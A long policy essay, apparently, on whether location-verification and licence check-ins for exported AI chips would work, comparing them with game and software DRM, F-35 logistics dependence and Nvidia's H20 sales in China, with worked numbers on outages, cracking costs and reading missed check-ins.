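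A vendor can also cut off a state without an order from the vendor's own government. In September, Smith (2025) told Microsoft employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft had been reviewing allegations about the unit published in *The Guardian*. "We are a company," Smith wrote, and companies decide what to offer their customers. Even a state that fully trusts the US government therefore has to consider the supplier's own policies.

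### The F-35's dependence on US systems

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that more than a dozen US allies fly or have ordered. Its crews rely on a ground-based computer system to track parts, schedule maintenance and plan missions. The original version, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), connects each squadron's server to a central server for its country, which connects to a main unit that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, runs in Texas. The Pentagon has spent several years replacing ALIS with ODIN.

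In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that all data from American F-35s passed through a single entry point and a single main unit, neither of which had a backup. It warned that a failure of either could take the whole fleet offline.

The F-35 is usually said to be able to go 30 days without contact. In its annual report for 2018, the Pentagon's operational test office attributed this figure to the F-35 programme office and recommended tests to demonstrate it. The figure was therefore a design claim that the testers did not consider proven.

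The F-35 has the same 30-day offline limit as Autodesk and Azure Local, but its limit describes how long a squadron can keep its aircraft airworthy and its records in order by itself, not when a licence expires. The Accountability Office reported in 2020 that ALIS sometimes signalled that a jet should be grounded because of missing or corrupt electronic records, even when maintenance staff knew the aircraft was safe. Squadron leaders sometimes accepted the risk and flew it anyway. A commander can overrule ALIS, but the owner of a chip with an enforcing check-in couldn't overrule its firmware.

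European worries about a "kill switch" in the F-35 fighter grew in March 2025, after the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine and paused intelligence-sharing. A spokesman for the German sensor maker Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that the idea was more than a rumour, but that blocking the mission-planning system would be an easier way to ground the jets. The F-35 programme office replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 wasn't a remote-controlled aircraft and he had no indication that it could be shut down remotely.

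Nobody has published evidence that contradicts these denials. But the denials are narrow, because the United States could ground a foreign fleet slowly by withholding spare parts and software. It could also stop updating the mission data files, which the jet uses to recognise enemy radars and missiles. Several allies prepare their files in laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. An F-35 without new files could take off, but it would gradually become worse at spotting threats, much as an old copy of Photoshop could not open images from newer cameras.

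Some F-35 buyers have tried to reduce their dependence. Israel negotiated the right to install its own electronic systems and do its own maintenance, which other customers didn't get. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said on a podcast that one could jailbreak an F-35 like an iPhone, but he didn't explain how. A state has far more money and expertise to crack software than a games pirate does, but a crack would not supply engines or spare parts.

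### Nvidia's H20 in China

The buyer in the H20 case was a rival of the United States. Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker AI chip that it could legally sell in China. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called security risks from backdoors in the chip, which are hidden ways to bypass a system's protections.

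The regulator published no technical evidence. It pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking on exported chips, and claimed that US experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House eleven weeks earlier, did not apply to any existing chip, but it helped Beijing cast suspicion on one already on sale.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, expanded on this in a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He mainly argued that a control hidden in hardware is a permanent weakness, because hackers and hostile governments would look for it too. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to decrypt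 messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted a product that the government could open.

Reber also rejected the comparison between a chip kill switch and a smartphone's "find my phone" and remote-wipe features. He argued that a phone's owner controls those features, whereas a chip's owner would not control the kill switch. He likened it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He did not object to software that monitors performance or reports faults with the user's knowledge and consent.

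The argument is strong against a shutdown command in hardware, but it doesn't count against every form of tracking. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence matches Reber's description of acceptable software when customers choose to install it. It matches less well for foreign neoclouds, because Nvidia now requires them to use it as a condition of doing business. Nvidia's vGPU software also slows a GPU that has no valid licence. Reber could fairly say that owners can do without vGPU because it is optional and runs in software, but Nvidia evidently doesn't object to every remote condition on how a chip performs.

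In August 2025, according to Bloomberg, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that the government had ordered data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

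Fear of backdoors can't fully explain why Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, since it had wanted them to buy Chinese chips for years and a security warning supported that policy. The companies seemed less worried. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Chinese firms still wanted Nvidia's chips. They may have underestimated the risk or judged that training competitive models mattered more.

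Beijing's position shifted when a better chip became available. After Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told to keep it out. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large internet companies. In late February 2026, Nvidia said it had yet to earn anything from those sales and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

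### Being watched, switched off or broken into

People discussing these cases often conflate the fear of being watched, the fear that a supplier or its government will switch a product off, and the fear that an intruder will break into the server and switch it off. Each fear depends on a different feature of the product, so a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

A reporting check-in raises the fear of being watched, and how much it reveals depends on the method. A delay-based location test reveals little more than which chip answered and what region it is in. Fleet Intelligence sends much more. If a defence ministry enrolled its machines, the records would show where its computing capacity was, how much it had and when the machines were busy. Encrypting the ministry's files would not hide any of this. Foreign F-35 customers had a similar complaint about ALIS, and Lockheed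 Martin developed a filter that lets them hold back some of their data.

A reporting check-in doesn't let the recipient switch the chip off, and the June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that could. States still have some reason to worry, because the information can lead to other penalties. A supplier that learns where chips are can refuse to sell more of them, or withhold repairs and updates. A chipmaker could also try to turn a reporting check-in into an enforcing one through a firmware update. 2K Games added an enforcing check-in to games years after people had bought them. An isolated data center could decline the update, but it would also miss security fixes.

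The danger from intruders depends mostly on what the server can do. If chips obeyed a remote shutdown command, anyone who stole the authority to send it could stop every chip at once, including those of customers on good terms with Washington. This is Reber's objection, and a state can accept it without distrusting the United States. Offline licences like those Petrie proposed would be harder to misuse. An intruder could block new licences, but each chip would run until its current allowance was gone, which might leave weeks to repair the damage. An intruder who copied the signing key could issue unlimited allowances to smuggled chips but couldn't cancel those that chips already held, so the theft would harm the regulator more than the customer.

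Someone who broke into a reporting service would mainly get its data, so a second party would be watching the customer. The software that sends the reports is a further risk because it runs on every enrolled server. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to a network-monitoring program from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers had installed them. Nvidia's agent is open-source and only takes readings, so a cautious ministry could inspect the code and build its own copy, but it would have to repeat the inspection for every update.

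### What states buy anyway

States have kept buying systems they couldn't fully control when nobody offered a comparable alternative. Denmark is the clearest case. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35, because the United States could disable the jets by stopping the supply of parts. Trump was then threatening to take over Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. In October 2025 Denmark announced it would buy 16 more F-35s, for a total of 43. European manufacturers had no stealth fighter to sell, and their planned one was more than a decade away.

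Britain also ordered 12 more F-35s in 2025. Spain had considered the jet but ruled it out that August in favour of European aircraft, accepting less stealth in return for more control and more work for European factories.

Office software and cloud services show a similar pattern. In June 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked the British government what the Khan case meant for its own use of Microsoft products. The government cited the company's denial and declined to comment further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). Germany's public administration still relied on American software in many places in January 2026, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Abhängigkeit von Microsoft* (2026) reported, although a German public company makes the package that the ICC adopted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70% of Europe's cloud market.

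The closest example for AI chips comes from the Gulf. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Humain belongs to the Saudi state's investment fund, and G42 has close ties to Abu Dhabi's ruling family. Neither had another supplier of comparable chips in such numbers. Both accepted reporting, but we can't infer from the sales whether they would have accepted a licence that could stop the chips from working.

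These purchases are weak evidence of trust, because a government can buy a system it distrusts and pay for alternatives at the same time. Denmark did both in the autumn of 2025. A month before it announced the extra F-35s, it chose the Franco-Italian SAMP/T over the American Patriot for long-range air defence. The government cited price and delivery time, but it could choose a European system because one was on sale.

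## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

Denmark could buy a European air-defence system because one was on sale, just as console buyers in 2013 could turn to the PlayStation 4. Some critics of chip tracking expect the same to happen with AI chips, with foreign makers selling hardware that carries no check. Their forecast is part of a wider argument from the history of DRM, which has four premises:

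1. Buyers rejected check-ins when they had a choice, as they did with the Xbox One.
2. When servers failed, checks locked out people who had paid, as they did with *Diablo III* and *SimCity*.
3. Crackers removed the checks, so pirates often got a better product than customers.
4. AI chips resemble games, consoles and professional software in the ways that produced these results.

If all four hold, owners will resist mandatory chip check-ins, server failures will stop honest users' work, and smugglers will get round the checks.

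The argument from precedent is harder to dismiss if it rests on what the episodes had in common, because a supporter of check-ins could put any single episode down to bad engineering or bad luck. The seller wanted the check but it burdened the owner, so owners had a reason to avoid it. A check strict enough to stop evaders also stopped some paying customers. And the check ran on a machine held by the person the seller wanted to restrain. An operating licence for AI chips would share all these features. A stopped chip also costs its owner far more than a stopped game, and an intelligence agency can spend far more on cracking the check than a hobbyist can.

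Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, drew the comparison in April 2024 while discussing reports from RAND and the Center for a New American Security, two American think tanks, on building governance functions into AI chips. In the scheme he describes, a chip would verify a signed licence before starting a job and then report its usage to the licence's issuer. Rohlf (2024) called this "conceptually very similar" to DRM "in its design, enforcement mechanisms, and implementation". He was describing a check-in that enforces a licence, and his comparison fits the Chip Security Act's landmark test much less well, because a landmark server times a chip's reply and can't issue or refuse a licence.

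Readers of technology news have made the comparison more bluntly. One anonymous commenter on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* hoped that Chinese GPUs would soon be good enough to buy, because "only market can effectively punish DRM plague". Another predicted that governments and companies would quickly boycott American technology. Two comments are weak evidence of what buyers will do, but they express the hope behind the first premise, that a competitor will sell chips without check-ins, as Sony did with consoles.

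### Where a dissatisfied buyer could go

Microsoft dropped its online check in 2013, when Sony was about to sell a comparable console without one. The Chip Security Act would apply to every covered chip exported from the United States, whoever makes it, so AMD couldn't win over Nvidia's foreign customers by leaving the mechanism out. A buyer who refused the mechanism would have to find a foreign chip or rent computing from someone else.

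For most firms, a foreign chip would be an expensive way to avoid a check. If an enforcing check-in failed badly enough to stop a company's whole fleet for three days every year, the company would lose about 0.8% of its annual output. On cost alone, it should keep the American chips unless the foreign ones did more than 99% as much work for the money. A reporting check-in doesn't stop any chips, so the foreign ones would have to be practically as good.

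Governments have reason to calculate differently, because being cut off once in a crisis may matter more to them than average losses. Beijing has already steered Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports industry concern that Huawei could fill the gap left by American restrictions. Congress is trying to keep that alternative weak. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the defence bill is set to include the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that supporters think the act could make it harder for China to develop chips that compete with Nvidia's.

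Renting is easier than changing chips. A developer in Jakarta who rents GPUs in Texas uses chips that nobody has exported, so the Act would not cover them. This would hardly concern the US government, since American courts have jurisdiction over the company that runs the data center. Chinese developers have often rented in Southeast Asia instead, and the US government is restricting that too. The Commerce Department acted against it in November, and so would provisions in the AI Overwatch Act, the third chip measure in the defence package. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit authority over rented computing.

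Chip buyers also face a different choice from the one console buyers faced. An Xbox customer could choose between a console with a check and one without. A neocloud in Malaysia now needs an American export licence for advanced chips, and its realistic alternative to a chip with a check may be no chip. AI Frontiers suggests that location verification could make it easier to sell to "swing states", countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. If so, some buyers will want the check because it gets them the chips.

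A critic can fairly answer that customers can resist without leaving immediately. Adobe's customers had poor substitutes and mostly stayed, but none of them could finance a rival to Photoshop. Several governments could finance a rival to Nvidia, even if it took ten years. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises this longer-term worry about whether embedded controls would preserve global trust in American technology. The precedents therefore support a forecast of lobbying, complaints and subsidies for foreign chips, but give little reason to expect firms to stop ordering American ones.

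### Who loses work when a server fails

A server failure can lock out an honest owner only if the system disables chips that miss a check-in, and the June text of the Act doesn't name such a mechanism. Infobae describes it as a limitation of the bill that officials could locate a diverted chip but couldn't deactivate it. That limitation also protects paying customers from being locked out by a server failure.

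Reporting can still hurt honest owners in other ways. In 2007 a faulty Microsoft server flagged genuine copies of Windows as pirated. If a faulty landmark listed 500 of a neocloud's chips as missing, the neocloud would keep operating, but it could lose its place in the queue for the next generation while it argued its case. Nvidia has not published a procedure for disputing such a report.

A reporting rule may also turn into something stricter. Each time officials locate a diverted chip they cannot disable, supporters of tougher controls gain an argument for adding an off switch. Foster already plans a bill that would require a licence to run advanced chips, and AI Frontiers suggests that geofencing could help an underfunded BIS. Either measure would make the record of server outages directly relevant.

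Engineers who design such switches have thought about outages. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each new chip. Each block performs an essential function, such as routing data, only while it has some allowance left. To get more, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup when the network fails. Such licences would have kept most customers working through Adobe's day-long login failure in 2014, though perhaps not through *SimCity*'s first week.

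His design has a weakness that the earlier outages didn't expose. A block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, and the owner can't store spare licences because each one is tied to a random number the block has just generated. If a data center lost power while the licence server was down, its chips would stay idle until the server returned or somebody delivered licences by another route, even if they had several days' allowance left before the power cut. Petrie's older firmware proposal would avoid this because it kept its counter in protected memory. He also sketches a variant that identifies licences by a running count instead of a random number, which might let an owner keep one in reserve.

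The worst failure on Petrie's list is the destruction of every copy of the signing keys, which would permanently disable the chips. He proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against this. Backups would not prevent a deliberate shutdown, however. *The Crew* became unplayable because Ubisoft chose to close its servers, and a state could likewise choose to disable its customers' chips while its keys were intact.

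### What a crack would have to do

Whether a crack for chips would spread as cheaply as one for a game depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If finding an attack costs F once and applying it costs c per chip, unlocking N chips costs F + cN, or F/N + c per chip. For a game, the equivalent cost per copy, c, is close to zero.

Rohlf argues that the cost of an attack on chips must, at best, grow in proportion to the number of chips. The cost per chip, c, would be tiny if one piece of code could exploit a memory-handling flaw shared by every chip, and large if an attacker had to extract a unique key from each chip with custom equipment.

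To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state spends $50 million finding a shared flaw and uses it on 100,000 chips. The attack costs $500 a chip. If every chip also needed $5,000 of laboratory work, the attack would cost $5,500 a chip, or $550 million in total. That would deter a small smuggler, but perhaps not a government. AI Frontiers cites a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, or roughly $37,000 each. Buyers paying that much might accept another 15% to cover the attack.

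Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to extract a key. Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip, where it is small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (ICML 2026) that someone with physical access might extract it. Someone with a stolen key could put an ordinary computer beside the landmark in Singapore and have it answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method recognised the same GPU with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

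Pirates had to crack *Assassin's Creed II* because the game wouldn't run without the check. If a chip merely reports, a smuggler can disconnect it from the outside network and keep computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that people could disable location pings or route them through proxy networks with relative ease. Disabling them is easy, but a proxy or any other detour would only leave the chip's location unconfirmed.

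Evading a reporting check-in is easier than cracking Denuvo, but unlike cracking a game, it leaves a gap in the records. To avoid that gap, a smuggler has to forge a convincing answer to the check-in, which is much harder.

A diverted chip also needs transport, a building and a great deal of electricity. In May 2025 Jensen Huang dismissed the idea that people were smuggling Nvidia's Blackwell systems into China, because each weighed nearly two tons. Eighteen months later Bloomberg traced one to a data center in Shanghai, Thomas reports in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*. A company working there had pledged the 72-chip machine as collateral for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg found the machine's serial number in the loan documents and ran it through a public warranty database. *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, in Korea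 JoongAng Daily, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025.

The rack's bulk evidently didn't keep it out of China. But unlike a cracked copy of Photoshop, the rack could be pledged as collateral, and the paperwork around a $14 million loan gave investigators evidence to find. With a 90-day check-in, the chips would have had to respond to a landmark or miss a report within about three months of being put into use in Malaysia. Journalists found the rack about a year after it shipped.

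The strongest reason to take the record of cracked DRM seriously is that some of those evading chip check-ins may be states. Rohlf notes that the secure processor in Apple's iPhone has held up well against attack, but he expects an adversary to invest far more in defeating an export control than anyone invests in unlocking a phone. He also warns that patches will be harder to deliver than they are for ordinary software, because the adversary has the hardware.

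Petrie's security blocks are meant to reverse the attacker's advantage. If thousands of circuits each control something essential, the attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Chip designers could also use several independent designs so that no single flaw defeats them all. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip. But new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace existing chips, so the first location checks will probably rely on firmware, which tends to be the same on every chip of a given model. A shared flaw is therefore most likely in the law's first years.

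### How much an export authority needs to catch

A game publisher wants payment for every copy, so catching one pirated copy in a hundred would gain it almost nothing. An export authority can benefit from a check that misses most individual chips, because the diversions it cares about most are large. Suppose each diverted chip has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n chips does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Someone who diverts ten chips has about a 90% chance of going unnoticed, while someone who diverts 1,000 is almost certain to trigger an alarm.

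Avellar and Grunewald argue similarly that verification can be valuable even if it can be evaded, provided that it makes evasion more costly. The difference in aims is the best reason to doubt that chips and games are alike in the relevant ways. But the 1% calculation depends on the alarms being independent. A smuggler who knew of a flaw shared by every chip could suppress all 1,000 alarms at once, and would be most likely to pay for such a flaw when planning a large diversion.

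Politicians may also want more than a good chance of noticing large diversions. Senator Elizabeth Warren told reporters before Huang's hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland. Small diversions can also add up. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government and company records and trade data to identify three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions. If hundreds of laboratories each obtained a few servers, an authority looking for large diversions could overlook a substantial total.

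A check also covers only the chips the authority knows to ask about. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities in the 1980s, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Afterwards, it began to consider a much broader range of information about each country. An export authority would similarly need shipping and financial records, like those that led to the Shanghai rack, to find chips that never entered its register.

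The difference in purpose also weakens the analogy with the Clipper chip. CAIS Action Fund replies to critics that a landmark test, unlike Clipper, has nothing to do with decryption. That is true of the landmark test, but it doesn't address Reber's objection to a shutdown command.

People who argue from precedent also draw on a skewed sample, because successful check-ins rarely make the news. At one licence check a month each, Adobe's 1.8 million subscribers in 2014 would have completed more than 20 million checks a year, but journalists covered the day when sign-in failed. Microsoft's KMS has renewed Windows activations inside companies for years, and few people outside IT departments have heard of it. Anyone who judges check-ins by the famous cases will overestimate how often they fail, though those cases still show how bad a failure can be.

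People who crack games announce their successes, sometimes on the day a game comes out. A state that had defeated the check on AI chips would want to keep that secret from the chipmaker, so the absence of a public crack would be poor evidence that the check worked.

### Reading a chip's silence

A diverted chip that goes offline stops checking in, so inspectors have to judge how suspicious missed check-ins are. Chips that have not been diverted also miss check-ins when they break, sit on shelves as spares, or lose their connection while somebody replaces a switch.

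Suppose smugglers have diverted 1% of an illustrative fleet of 100,000 exported chips, and all 1,000 are silent, meaning they fail to check in. In any given check-in interval, 3% of the other 99,000 chips are also silent, which is 2,970. The authority therefore sees 3,970 silent chips, of which about 25% are diverted. In general, if a share d of all chips is diverted, all diverted chips are silent, and a share h of the other chips is silent, the probability that a silent chip is diverted is d ÷ (d + (1 − d) × h).

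| Share of chips diverted | 1% of honest chips silent | 3% of honest chips silent | 10% of honest chips silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 5% | 84% | 64% | 34% |
| 10% | 92% | 79% | 53% |

Nobody knows which row is correct. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. If those were only 1% of exports, the world would have bought 200 million such chips in those two years. Even at $10,000 each, they would have cost $2 trillion, several times Nvidia's revenue over the period. Either the true share is well above 1% or Epoch's estimate is much too high. AI Frontiers cites a separate estimate of 100,000 chips for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

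If 25% of silent chips have been diverted, silence justifies an inquiry but not a penalty, because three in four accusations would be wrong. Silence would still help inspectors choose which chips to check. An inspector picking at random from the whole fleet would need to check about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding a diverted one, but only 11 if picking from the silent chips.

The authority can identify diverted chips more reliably by waiting for a second missed check-in. If legitimate chips missed each check-in independently, only 0.09% of them would miss two in a row, and a chip that did would have about a 92% chance of having been diverted. But in practice a broken chip stays broken, so the misses are not independent. If half of the legitimate chips that missed one check-in also missed the next, the probability of diversion would rise only from 25% to 40%, and with a 90-day interval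 the smuggler would have gained another three months.

Sorting the silent chips by owner is more useful. An honest neocloud with 1,000 chips should have about 30 silent ones, mostly spares and failures that it can list. If 600 are silent, either the site has lost its connection or somebody has moved the chips, and a phone call and a visit would show which. In the example, the 1,000 diverted chips might have come from two or three buyers, while the 2,970 innocent ones would be scattered across many, so there would be far fewer suspicious owners than suspicious chips.

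The authority can then begin with requests that don't require travel and send inspectors only when those don't resolve a case. Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests suit silent chips well, because an owner can ship a dead chip to an embassy as easily as a working one. If a quarter of an owner's silent chips were missing, requesting ten at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 94% of the time. If the answer is unsatisfactory, Avellar and Grunewald propose a video walkthrough or an on-site inspection, and they suggest using attestation during the visit. The inspector should also test that the machines work, since smugglers have already fooled inspectors with replicas.

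Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be unannounced. An owner who knew the date of a visit could borrow chips for the day to replace any that were missing. A missed check-in would at least give inspectors a reason to arrive at short notice.

All of this requires staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and at the rates assumed here, almost 400,000 chips in a register of ten million would fail to report in each interval. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, TechCrunch reported that Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory", so somebody has to compare its readings with a list of the chips that ought to be reporting. Nobody has said who will keep that list.

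A cleverer smuggler would forge check-ins so that diverted chips appeared to be in the right location. If half of the diverted chips, or 500, sent forged check-ins, the chance that a silent chip was diverted would fall from 25% to 14%.

### The Xbox One rule in a data center

If a regulator applied Microsoft's 2013 rule to a neocloud with 10,000 chips, each chip would have to check in every 24 hours at its registered site and every hour anywhere else. The hourly limit corresponds to the shorter limit Microsoft set for people playing on someone else's console.

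If the rule only required chips to report, it would mostly produce paperwork. With 3% of honest chips silent, the company would miss about 300 reports a day, or nearly 110,000 a year. Spending five minutes on each would take officials more than 9,000 hours, or over four full-time jobs for one customer. Most of the 300 would be the same spares and broken chips every day, so software could filter them out. With a 90-day interval, the company would miss only about 1,200 reports a year, but a thief could have almost three months before a missed report revealed the theft.

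If the regulator's server failed for a whole day, all 10,000 chips would miss their report, but every customer's work would continue. If somebody stole 100 chips, the chips would still work for whoever had them, but the number missing their report would rise from about 300 to 400, which the neocloud and the regulator could both notice by the next day.

An enforcing check-in under this rule would stop a chip 24 hours after its last successful contact. Suppose chips renew only when their time runs out, with expiry times spread evenly through the day, and the server fails for six hours. A quarter of the chips would stop, for three hours each on average, so the neocloud would lose 7,500 chip-hours if every chip worked alone. If it instead rents out the chips in ten training clusters of 1,000, the first licence in each cluster would typically expire within two minutes of the failure, and the other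 999 chips would have to wait. The neocloud would then lose almost 60,000 chip-hours. At a rent of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $180,000, compared with $22,500 if the chips worked alone.

A cable cut that isolated the building for more than a day would stop every chip in it. A site with no outside connection could never run the chips for longer than a day, which would put it in the same position as the soldiers whom Microsoft advised to buy an Xbox 360. If the neocloud moved 500 chips to a new building before the regulator updated its register, those chips would be on the one-hour limit, and a two-hour network fault would stop them all.

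The neocloud could avoid most of the losses from server failures by renewing every hour, so that each chip always had at least 23 hours left. Hourly renewal would help little if a restart erased the allowance, as in Petrie's design, because a cluster that crashed during those six hours couldn't start again.

The enforcing rule, unlike the reporting rule, would shut down the 100 stolen chips within a day, which would make them much less attractive to thieves. The neocloud might welcome this if it controlled the shutoff, as a phone's owner does. But if it could sign its own renewals, it could also sell the chips to a buyer in Shenzhen and keep renewing them there.
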